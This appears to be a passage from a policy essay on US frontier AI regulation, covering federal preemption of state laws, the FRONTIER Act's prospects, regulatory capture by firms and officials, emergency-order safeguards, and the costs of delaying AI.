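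*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Fiefia opposed even a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers has a good case for common definitions and reporting forms. But a weak federal law that blocked stronger state laws would leave developers with less reason to slow down than they have now. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute sensibly suggests keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready (Capitol Releases).

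If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new session begins in January, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new session, but with 56 Senate seats they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

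### Who writes and enforces the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act reduces one form of capture by exempting companies that never train a model above its computing threshold, so most start-ups would have no new duties. But a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer would still face costs that the first five could more easily afford.

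Leading firms can also use their influence to weaken a law. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Until then, the October draft is a serious reason to doubt that the company's lobbying matches its chief executive's principles.

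Regulators also have their own interests. Le Pogam complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI at length but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials who can stop a model could use that power to punish a critic or favour a friendly company.

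The FRONTIER Act would give developers a quick hearing and a right to go to court, and would require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress every emergency order. These checks would make abuse harder but would also give companies ways to delay a justified order. Both problems would be smaller if orders took effect at once but expired within weeks unless a judge extended them.

### What delay would cost

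If AI could eventually prevent half of all deaths, as assumed earlier, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million deaths and a 75-day delay to about six million. This is the strongest objection to slowing down, but the six million estimate holds only if every medical advance arrives 75 days later. New drugs also need clinical trials and factories, which can take years however capable the AI is. Amodei's waiting period would not stop medical researchers from using a new model, so it would delay only the benefits of later models.

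The economic estimates are less certain. Schruers' trade group calculates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would increase tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of slowing five frontier developers.

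A law can also create the power to slow down without using it immediately. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, calls the ability to hold back AI when safety requires it "capability restraint". *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) treats it as one of three things that safety depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risks. Congress could hire inspectors, write tests and settle appeal procedures now, with little harm to medicine or the economy. Officials might misuse the power, or its existence might reassure the public even though nobody was willing to use it. But a government that waited for an emergency would have to find inspectors and agree on tests while the dangerous work continued.
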